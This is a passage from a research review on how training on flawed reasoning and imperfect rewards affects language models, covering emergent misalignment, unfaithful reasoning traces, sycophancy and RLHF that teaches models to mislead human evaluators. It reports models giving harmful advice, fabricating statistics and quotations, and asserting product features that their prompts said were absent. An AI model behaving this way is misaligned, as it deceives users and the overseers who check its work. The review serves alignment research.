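Fine-tuning barely changed MiMo's pass rate. Olmo's fell by 4.5 points, but the pretrained version had far fewer countable items, so its pass rates before and after fine-tuning are hard to compare. Pass rates fell further, by about 14 and 10 points, when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo's pass rate.

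Han and colleagues think the reward is partly responsible, because it is based on format and final answers. When they applied a common reward for reasoning steps to responses from the DeepSeek-R1 family, self-contradictory responses scored slightly higher on average than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63). DPO may instead have caused some of Olmo's fall, if the final version in their comparison went through that stage, as the version Dhoot tested did.

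The scoring also fails a model that spots the planted error, says so and returns to its original answer, because the argument didn't influence its position. Training that makes a model better at rejecting bad arguments could therefore lower its score. That probably isn't the main explanation, since unexplained changes of position were the most common failure across the twelve models in the wider test. But the comparison again doesn't identify the cause, because it doesn't hold the training data fixed between stages or vary how many flawed traces the data contains.

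### Right answers that contradict the trace

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, through reinforcement learning. The training set had about 32,000 questions on spatial relations and 15,000 on counting, and some runs added 2,100 geometry problems. A response earned a reward of 1 for a right answer in the proper format and 0.1 for the format alone.

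Accuracy on five tests rose during training, while the share of responses that were both correct and consistent with their own trace generally fell. In one example, the model is asked how many curtains are in a picture. The trace contains a long argument that there is one, but the model then picks the option for two, which is correct. Zhao and colleagues point out that this consistency is weaker than faithfulness, because a trace can agree with an answer without having helped produce it. They also report that results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets.

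In the runs without added captions or reasoning, the model had no flawed traces to imitate, so the drift can occur without them. A reward that ignores the trace may be enough to cause it. When the researchers rewarded right answers only if the trace agreed with them, the trace and answer stayed consistent. But combining that rule with training on helpful and misleading captions caused a new problem. The resulting model was shown a picture of carrot sticks with a caption that called them celery. It repeated the caption in its trace and answered "celery sticks", so its trace and answer agreed but were both wrong.

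Some evidence suggests that imitation can help. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small Llama model on reasoning traces made its reasoning more faithful. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make traces more useful for monitoring, depending on the training data, but it does not do this by making the model depend on them more.

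Isolating the effect of flawed data would require fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model on traces that differ only in how many wrong steps precede a right answer, then editing each copy's steps to see whether its answers change accordingly. Bhambri and colleagues came close by using wrong labels and facts, but they did not edit the traces. The misprint experiment shows that flawed steps can cause skipping in tiny models. Studies of larger models show that faithfulness changes during training, but nobody has yet separated the causes.

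### When there is no other route

A model can ignore its written steps only if it can reach the answer without them. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted single steps in reasoning traces and measured how far the model's confidence in the right answer dropped. On grade-school maths, the right answer lost almost all of its margin over the next-best answer in two of the three models. On simple logic puzzles, Google's Gemma-2-9B was right 99% of the time, and corrupting a step made it more confident in the right answer.

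In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the whole arrangement after each one. Without written steps, every capable model was at chance (1 in 24) on problems with four or more swaps, so the models needed the steps to solve them. Xin then replaced one arrangement in the trace with a wrong one and checked whether the model continued from it. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so 16% to 18% of the time, while those with 14 billion parameters did so 97% to 100% of the time.

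Post-training made almost no difference to this in Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, which fits the protective effect of a wide difficulty gap. It also means an error in a step carries through to the answer. None of the 25 models Xin tested returned to the correct arrangement more than 6% of the time.

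## Whether training on false arguments spreads to other behaviour

The maze models wrote bad maze logs because they had trained on them, but narrow training sometimes has much wider effects. In the first reported case of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), these included telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for the eradication of humanity.

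Unlike insecure code, which can hurt people, a wrong step in a word problem is usually harmless. If training on harmless false arguments does affect a model's other behaviour, the model might make more mistakes on other subjects, become more dishonest, or produce unsound arguments that are more persuasive.

Many studies of emergent misalignment ask models Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if its coherence is above 50 and its alignment is below 30. This method detects malice and harmful advice, but a model that shows either may or may not also be dishonest.

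### Guessing who wrote a blog post

Africa and Pfau ran the most direct test in July 2026. They gave Qwen2.5-32B 400 blog posts by writers of known gender and asked it to make the most compelling case it could from the text about each writer's gender, then commit to an answer. It named the wrong gender for 29% of the posts, usually after fluent reasoning.

They then trained copies of the model on its own arguments. Any training can change a model, so they compared true and false arguments in two ways:

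- **Filtered:** one copy learned from transcripts that had reached the right answer, and another from transcripts that had reached the wrong one.
- **Overwritten:** two copies learned from the same 284 correct transcripts, but in one set the researchers had reversed the final answer. The reasoning might favour a female author and the last line say "male".

The filtered false examples contain reasoning that supports their wrong answers, while the reasoning in the overwritten ones contradicts the answer given. The overwritten pair is the more controlled comparison because only the answer differs.

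The tests covered topics unrelated to authorship. The main one was a set of 90 questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Anthropic's Claude judged how far each answer adopted the official framing, avoided the question, covered the facts and acknowledged the documented record. Other tests covered false premises, common misconceptions, social bias, flattery of the user, lying under pressure (the MASK benchmark) and behaviour in simulated agent tasks.

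True and false training usually had nearly identical effects. On the censorship questions, all four copies used the official framing about 14 percentage points less than the original model. Copies given true and false training were also equally evasive. Something in the training other than the falsehood had therefore changed the model. Africa and Pfau found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and also when they used reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation.

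However, a reasonable argument can reach a false answer. Suppose a woman writes a post about football, and the model infers from it that the author is a man. The inference is no worse than when a man wrote the post. The filtered true and false sets may therefore have contained reasoning of much the same quality, and the overwritten sets contained identical reasoning up to the last line. The experiment is good evidence that false conclusions alone do not spread dishonesty, but weaker evidence about flawed reasoning.

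Africa and Pfau also looked for false arguments that conflicted with what the model represented. They sampled 16 answers to each post, had a judge score them for persuasiveness regardless of correctness, and kept 34 that were persuasive but false. A probe of the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning, recovered the true gender in 74% of those cases. With only 34 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 85%. The probe shows that the model contained information about the author's gender, but not that it used this information or would have given the correct gender if asked.

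Training on the 34 arguments had a slightly stronger effect. The copy trained on them was the most dishonest in that comparison on the censorship questions, and it was the only one so far to use more of the official framing. But its MASK results did not change, and Africa and Pfau did not run the full set of tests on it. They also told the model in the prompt that it was a deceiver who privately knew the truth, but this had no consistent effect.

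### Answers the model does not believe

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reported much larger effects in November 2026, also with harmless content. They used grade-school maths problems, trivia, cooking questions and the rules of sports. A model wrote wrong answers and rewrote them three times, making them more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five training sets.

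One maths problem says that the maximum reward in a game is half of 240, and that a program earned 90% of it. The answer is 108. Here are solutions that a small Qwen model wrote:

| Training set | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Least wrong | Half of 240 is 120, and the program got 90% of 120 | 110 |
| Middle | The maximum is 360, and 360 × 0.9 = 324 | 324 |
| Most wrong | The program got 10% of 480, so 480 × 0.5 = 240 | 240 |

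The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of Betley and colleagues' questions after training on the least wrong maths solutions, and to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. Copies trained on correct answers gave misaligned answers at the same rate as the original model.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured the model's belief using both the probabilities it gave to true and false options in multiple-choice questions and a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became. The correlation was above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions and above 0.7 on a second set.

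After training, the model wrote false answers but still preferred the true option in multiple-choice questions. The probe was less able to distinguish the false answers from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

The 60% figure is a poor guide to ordinary flawed reasoning for two reasons. First, solutions in the most wrong set are often nonsense, which an ordinary check would catch. Training on the solutions closest to ordinary slips led to only 4%, and even training on harmless preferences can have that much effect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned a model on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. Second, only the maths sets contain arguments.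 The trivia, cooking and sports answers are single sentences, so they test the effect of false claims.

Disbelief is also hard to separate from absurdity, because the model believes the most absurd answers least. A model might simply learn to answer every question badly, and a bad answer to a question about how to make money quickly could easily be harmful.

The researchers' experiments with single facts deal with this problem better. They chose 12 facts that the model clearly represented as true, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union. For each fact, they made two training sets that asserted the same falsehood. For the "instructed" version, they prompted the model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won. For the "immersive" version, they used a prompt describing a world in which Remain had won. They removed the prompts before training.

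On Betley and colleagues' questions, the instructed version caused more misalignment than the other version for all 12 facts. Both versions assert the same false fact, so its absurdity can't explain the difference. The more strongly the probe still favoured the truth after instructed training, the more misaligned the model was (r = 0.96, excluding one fact, about Pluto, that did not fit).

The difference might still have a cause other than belief. The instructed answers came from a model that was deliberately answering incorrectly, which may have affected their wording. A simple classifier that counted words told the two versions apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact it had not seen. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), student models picked up misalignment from a misaligned teacher model even when the training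 text looked harmless. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have strong evidence that belief and misalignment are linked, but weaker evidence that the conflict in belief causes the misalignment.

### Incorrect advice

Bad advice causes emergent misalignment more reliably than false trivia does. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. GPT-4o had written 6,000 questions per area, each with a correct response, an obviously incorrect one and a subtly incorrect one.

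The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtle ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot. Both kinds made the model broadly misaligned. After training on incorrect car advice, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make quick money.

Training on subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment on average than training on obviously incorrect advice. This is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors. But the scoring may explain some of the difference. The grader classed satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new samples. Models trained on obvious errors gave more of these answers, so some of their bad behaviour may not have been counted.

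This seems to conflict with the finding by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues that milder errors do less damage. The difference in subject matter may explain the conflict, because a subtle mistake in a recipe leaves the answer less wrong than an obvious one would, while subtly bad medical advice can be as dangerous as the obvious kind.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of incorrect responses. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. With 5% incorrect responses, the misalignment score was zero, but an internal feature associated with toxic characters had already become more active. Strengthening that feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

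They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character when it first trains on human text. A malicious or sarcastic character would give bad advice, so strengthening that character helps the model predict all the bad advice it is later trained on. The model then picks up the character's other habits too. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) supports part of this, finding that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for a model to learn than misbehaviour confined to one subject.

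If this is right, training on innocent mistakes should cause less misalignment than training on sabotage, because a confused student also makes mistakes. But the incorrect maths in the OpenAI study also caused misalignment. This may be because a model asked to write thousands of wrong solutions produces text that looks more like sabotage than confusion.

Chua and colleagues reported in *Thought Crime* (2025) that reasoning models are vulnerable too. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect responses, it also became misaligned. In its reasoning traces, the model sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy", so a reader could sometimes see that it had changed.

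Examples of bad advice also differ in how much damage they do. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly each training example pushed a model towards misaligned answers, then checked the estimates by retraining the model without certain examples. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

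An automatic harmfulness rating predicted only part of this influence, and the most influential examples differed between models. So a developer can't estimate the risk just by counting bad examples, or rely fully on another model to find the worst ones.

### Other tests of mistaken mathematics

Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, such as evil or a tendency to flatter. It also reports that training on invalid solutions to maths problems can make a model more inclined to evil, a finding that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues built on. Later studies that measured deception after training on mistaken maths have had mixed results.

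Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on Chen and colleagues' maths data. On one part of the MASK benchmark, the model scored 34.3 for honesty after training on wrong maths, compared with 56.9 after training on correct maths. On another part, which asks for disinformation, it scored higher after training on wrong maths.

The models were also tested on DeceptionBench, which counts a model as deceptive if its reasoning agrees with its belief but its final output contradicts it. The deception rate was 24.0% after training on correct maths, 24.3% after subtly wrong maths and 31.1% after severely wrong maths. The published percentages imply about 180 scored scenarios, so a gap of seven points could be chance. Subtle errors, which are more likely to survive in real training data, made almost no difference.

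Domingues and colleagues tested eight models after training on each of 13 datasets. After training on overtly wrong maths, the models gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight main questions, to two decimal places. But their average score for deception rose by 0.31. This score expresses the increase as a share of the room left for it:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

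Here r is the rate of deceptive answers, which was already between 46% and 70% in the original models. For a model that started at 60%, a score of 0.31 would mean a rise to about 72%.

Copies trained on correct answers to the same questions barely changed, so the wrong answers probably contributed to the increases. But the judge compared each response with a fact that the model shouldn't contradict and did not check what the model believed, so confusion about the facts could also have raised the score. Domingues and colleagues found no sign that a loss of ability explained the increases, but they couldn't rule it out.

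### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests. Africa and Pfau looked mainly for dishonesty and did not report results on Betley and colleagues' questions, while Villegas-Suarez and colleagues looked mainly for harmful or unethical answers. Both could be right if training on false answers makes a model behave badly without making it systematically dishonest.

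**Harmful content.** Training on harmful advice makes emergent misalignment more likely, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results suggest that misalignment can emerge without it. Two automatic filters flagged at most about 2% of their false-fact examples as harmful, compared with 76% to 99% of examples of bad medical and financial advice. But errors in harmless examples had to be severe to have much effect.

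**Prior belief** explains the contrast best. Qwen2.5-32B can have had only a weak belief about a blog author's gender, since even Africa and Pfau's best attempts to elicit it were right only about 80% of the time. One of the most wrong trivia answers was that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico, and a model is far more certain that this is false. If misalignment depends on how strongly the model disbelieves its training data, the blog arguments should have had a small effect. A direct test would require repeating the blog experiment with questions that the model is sure about.

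Training on the same false fact did more damage when a model told to answer incorrectly had written the text. But Africa and Pfau's deceiver prompt made no consistent difference, so deceptive framing alone doesn't seem to be enough to increase the damage.

The 34 persuasive false arguments may have been too few to affect other behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found that 1% of their bad-advice data (59 examples) did not cause substantial misalignment, but 5% (295 examples) had about as much effect as the full set. The overwritten sets in the blog experiment had 284 examples, so their size alone does not easily explain the null result.

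The strength of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appears late, after a model has almost finished learning its narrow task, and that stopping earlier can often prevent it. Domingues and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth of the rate Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used for their main model. This may partly explain why training on wrong maths had such different effects on answers to Betley and colleagues' questions in the two studies.

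The effect varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, whereas every model that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the average increase across all eight behaviours ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. But the choice of model probably doesn't explain Africa and Pfau's result, because in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a Qwen model of the same size gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time after training on harmful text.

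Askin and colleagues trained models on harmful responses in three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more easily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. In a separate experiment with an artificial language, it spread further from tasks that the model had learned well. Spread from identifying authors to answering questions about censored events would therefore be less likely, because Qwen2.5-32B identifies authors poorly and the two tasks have little in common.

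The measurements can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but much of that effect came from differences in response length. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that some models behaved well on general questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training data. Africa and Pfau chose tests far from the blog task, which is the right way to look for broad spread but could miss behaviour that appears only in settings similar to that task.

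### Errors, dishonesty and persuasion

None of these experiments tested whether readers found a model's unsound arguments more convincing after training.

| Study | Errors | Dishonesty | Persuasiveness of unsound arguments after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and Pfau | false premises and misconceptions | MASK and censorship questions | not measured |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | knowledge and new questions in the trained subjects | internal signs of dishonesty | not measured |
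| Wang and colleagues | factual mistakes | deception, after training on cheating at code | not measured |
| Hu and colleagues | knowledge, maths and coding | MASK and DeceptionBench | not measured |
| Domingues and colleagues | made-up facts and general ability | contradiction of a known fact | not measured |

The evidence for more errors is strongest on questions similar to the training data. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked new questions in the subjects they had trained the model on, its answers were about as wrong as its training examples. Its general knowledge scores mostly did not drop. In the single-fact experiments, however, those scores came from the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers, and in that format it still gave true answers higher probability. Those scores don't show whether it would write true answers when responding freely.

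There is fairly strong evidence that training on harmful advice makes models more dishonest, weaker evidence for mistaken maths, and almost none for the blog arguments.

Africa and Pfau came closest to measuring persuasiveness. A judge scored the arguments they chose for training, but they did not report scores for arguments the model wrote afterwards. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recorded how fluent their wrong solutions were, but only in the training data. Domingues and colleagues turned off their models' reasoning modes, so there were no reasoning traces to judge.

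The average coherence of responses fell in all eight models, though by almost nothing in the two newest. This is slight evidence that the models did not become more persuasive in general, because incoherent text is usually less convincing. But a model could become less coherent on average and still write a few very convincing bad arguments.

A proper test would train matched copies of a model, one on sound arguments and the other on unsound arguments of similar fluency. Both copies would then argue about new subjects, and readers who did not know which copy wrote each argument would say which conclusions they accepted. Someone else would have to check the arguments for soundness, because readers' acceptance alone would not distinguish a model that had become better at arguing in general from one that had become better at arguing for falsehoods. Imitation may not be the main way models learn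 to write convincing but unsound arguments, since rewarding convincing text encourages such arguments more directly.

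## How rewards can select for persuasive error

A model trained by supervised fine-tuning learns to write arguments about as convincing as its examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because the model learns from its own new attempts. If a judge gives extra credit for convincing arguments, the model can become more convincing than any example it has seen.

A reward based on an answer key doesn't depend on how well an argument reads, but many tasks have no key. For those tasks, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People grade or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to favor confident wrong arguments, the reward model can learn to favor them too.

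### A score with two parts

We can write the judge's score for an answer y as

$$S(y) = C(y) + P(y)$$

where C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and P is the extra credit the judge gives because the answer seems convincing. A perfect judge would have P = 0 for every answer.

Take the cyclist who covers 20 km at 10 km/h and another 20 km at 20 km/h, for whom the right average is about 13.3 km/h. Suppose a model writes four kinds of answer (the figures are invented):

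| Answer | How often | C | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, after muddled working | 30% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 13.3, with one line of symbols | 40% | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 13.3, with each step explained | 25% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 15, with a confident explanation of the mean-of-speeds rule | 5% | 0 | 1.8 | **1.8** |

On average, this judge gives right answers 1.35 points and wrong ones 0.34, so it would look reliable in an ordinary test. But if the model writes one answer of each kind and we keep the highest-scoring one, we keep a wrong answer.

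Choosing the top-scoring attempt out of N is called best-of-N selection. Here, the chosen answer is wrong with probability

$$1 - 0.95^N + 0.30^N$$

The first two terms give the chance that at least one attempt is the confident error, which then wins. The last term gives the chance that every attempt is muddled.

| Attempts (N) | Chosen answer is wrong | Confident errors as a share of all errors |
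|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 14% |
| 4 | 19% | 96% |
| 16 | 56% | over 99% |
| 64 | 96% | over 99% |

Selecting from four attempts nearly halves the error rate, because the judge is good at rejecting muddled attempts. But almost all the remaining errors are confident ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement without noticing that the remaining mistakes are much harder for a reader to spot. With more attempts, at least one nearly always contains the rare confident error, and accuracy collapses.

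Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. Best-of-N selection makes a behaviour more common only if that behaviour is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers, and a larger N gives more weight to the very top. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In the idealised version that they analyse, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

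$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta S(y)}$$

Here β sets how hard training pushes towards a high score. In the cyclist example, β = 1 lowers the error rate from 35% to 20%, but β = 10 raises it to 59%. In this idealised setting, neither method could make the confident error more common if the model never wrote it at the start.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. A reward model's average performance can therefore hide the questions on which it favors false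 agreement.

### Readers with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. They took models trained only by imitation, trained them further with imperfect rewards, and compared the two versions.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two options and then argued for it, so the argument is a justification rather than a reasoning trace. The starting model was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 531 answers with arguments. Wen and colleagues then tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about these passages and the other on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots.

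The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The starting model had learned to imitate correct programs. In a pilot study, people checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model had written an output, and both earned more for correct verdicts. The table compares the models before and after reward training. False acceptance is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

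| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After reward training, false acceptance rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS, but the models barely got better at either task. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the training, so the rise did not come from just a few of them. They also tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes on QuALITY both times and spending slightly longer on the programs from the reward-trained model.

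The imitation-only model's errors were often easy to notice. In one case, it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After reward training, the model argued consistently for its wrong answer and supported it with invented or selectively chosen quotations. In a question about the effects of open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators tended to write. An evaluator accepted one such program, which passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but not the imitation-only model's attempt, which passed 58.3%.

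Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded matching the true answer or passing every official test. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the flawed rewards, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the result. They tried a probe that had detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

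### The missing passages

A reanalysis of the code has cast doubt on how much of this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the QuALITY model chose the same letter about 98% of the time after reward training. The imitation-only version had already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

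They traced this to the inputs. During reward training, the code cut each passage to a small fraction of its length. GPT-4o compared the cut passages with the full ones and judged that about 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. In terms of the score model, the model could hardly improve C and could raise its score only through P.

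Chandna and colleagues then reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and its judge, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They also tried the new model and prompts with the cut passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. That pattern seems to depend on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

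The programming experiment has a milder form of the same problem. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate. According to Chandna and colleagues, the team said that a reward model without the passage represents a person without time to check a long text. The team also points out that it never instructed or directly rewarded the model to deceive people, though it accepts that what counts as unintended is debatable. The reply is reasonable about the judge, since real evaluators often can't check a source, but it is weaker about the model's own input, because a developer who wanted right answers would not hide the passage from the model.

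The reanalysis leaves several things untouched:

- Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The people in the original study really did accept more wrong outputs after the reward training.
- They did not rerun QuALITY with the task-specific reward, which produced the 24.1-point rise, or the programming task. They expect the task-specific setting to have the same problem, because that reward model never saw the passages either.
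- They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in standard training.

The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody asked people to judge those answers. This matters because accuracy can improve while the remaining errors become more convincing, as the best-of-four row in the table above shows. The rerun is good evidence that a model with the facts learns to use them, but it doesn't show that the model's remaining mistakes are easy to catch.

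### When the model has the facts

An experiment can avoid the objection about missing passages by giving the model the relevant facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models acting as shopping assistants. The user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that it lacks the feature, or given no information about it. The study compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded it for immediate user satisfaction.

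| What the assistant was told about the feature | Said the product had it, before RLHF | Said the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the bottom row, the prompt gave the model the relevant fact, and after training the model usually contradicted it. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about what was true.

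Compared with the QuALITY result, this is better evidence that rewarding approval can favour falsehood over available facts. But the reward was extreme, since it measured users' satisfaction before they could discover the problem. The experiment also counted false claims about products without testing whether the arguments for them were sound or became more convincing.

Training against model judges can produce a similar divergence. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models trained against judges that did not reason before scoring received rising scores from those judges but falling scores from a stronger one. Reinforcement learning can also affect the reasoning itself. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that models trained towards aims that conflict with later instructions wrote reasoning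 that justified breaking those instructions.

### Imitation and selection compared

Two studies have compared imitation with reward-based methods by measuring how far people changed their minds on political questions, and their results conflict. Neither study measured whether the arguments were sound.

The larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 participants across three experiments. People in the UK used a percentage scale to give their opinion on an issue before and after talking with a model that was trying to change their minds. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. They also trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

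Imitation added 0.26 percentage points to the average change of opinion, which was not statistically significant, but best-of-12 selection added 2.32 points. For the smaller Llama model, selection raised the effect of a conversation from about 6 points to about 9. Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 gained much less, 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because those models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

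The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The reward model predicted only changes of opinion, so its score had no separate term for correctness. Each claim that sounds checkable raises the model's score, whether or not it is true.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the opposite order. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments and finally applied preference optimisation to pairs of arguments that differed in persuasiveness. Each of 835 Americans read texts from one source on ten political issues.

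| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
| Conspiracy training, then imitation of persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Imitation produced a clear gain (a standardised difference of 0.30), while preference optimisation added almost nothing (0.03). Oddly, GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, even though it had personal information about each reader and was instructed to persuade, so the measure may miss some persuasion.

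The two studies' different results may be explained by what each method had to work with. A small model trained on conspiracy websites had a lot to learn from good examples, so imitation helped it. The preference stage then reused arguments from the same dataset instead of having a judge score new attempts by the model. Hackenburg's reward model chose from fresh replies at every turn, so it could select those that were more persuasive than the model's usual output. Imitation can therefore make a model more persuasive when the examples are better than what it already writes, and selection can make it more persuasive still if its attempts vary enough.

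### When selected answers become training data

The two routes can also reinforce each other. A developer can keep the answers that a judge scores highest and fine-tune the next model on them, much as answer filtering keeps those that match a key. The score model suggests what would happen, but this is an inference, and none of these studies has tested the full cycle.

Suppose the developer keeps the best of four attempts at each question like the cyclist's, and a new model learns to reproduce the selected answers in the same proportions. Its error rate is 19%, down from 35%, which looks like success. The developer then repeats the process with the new model. Choosing the best of four twice is equivalent to choosing the best of 16 once, so the error rate rises to 56%. After a third round, it is 96%. Each round selects only mildly, but the effect compounds because each new model starts from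 the answers selected in the round before.

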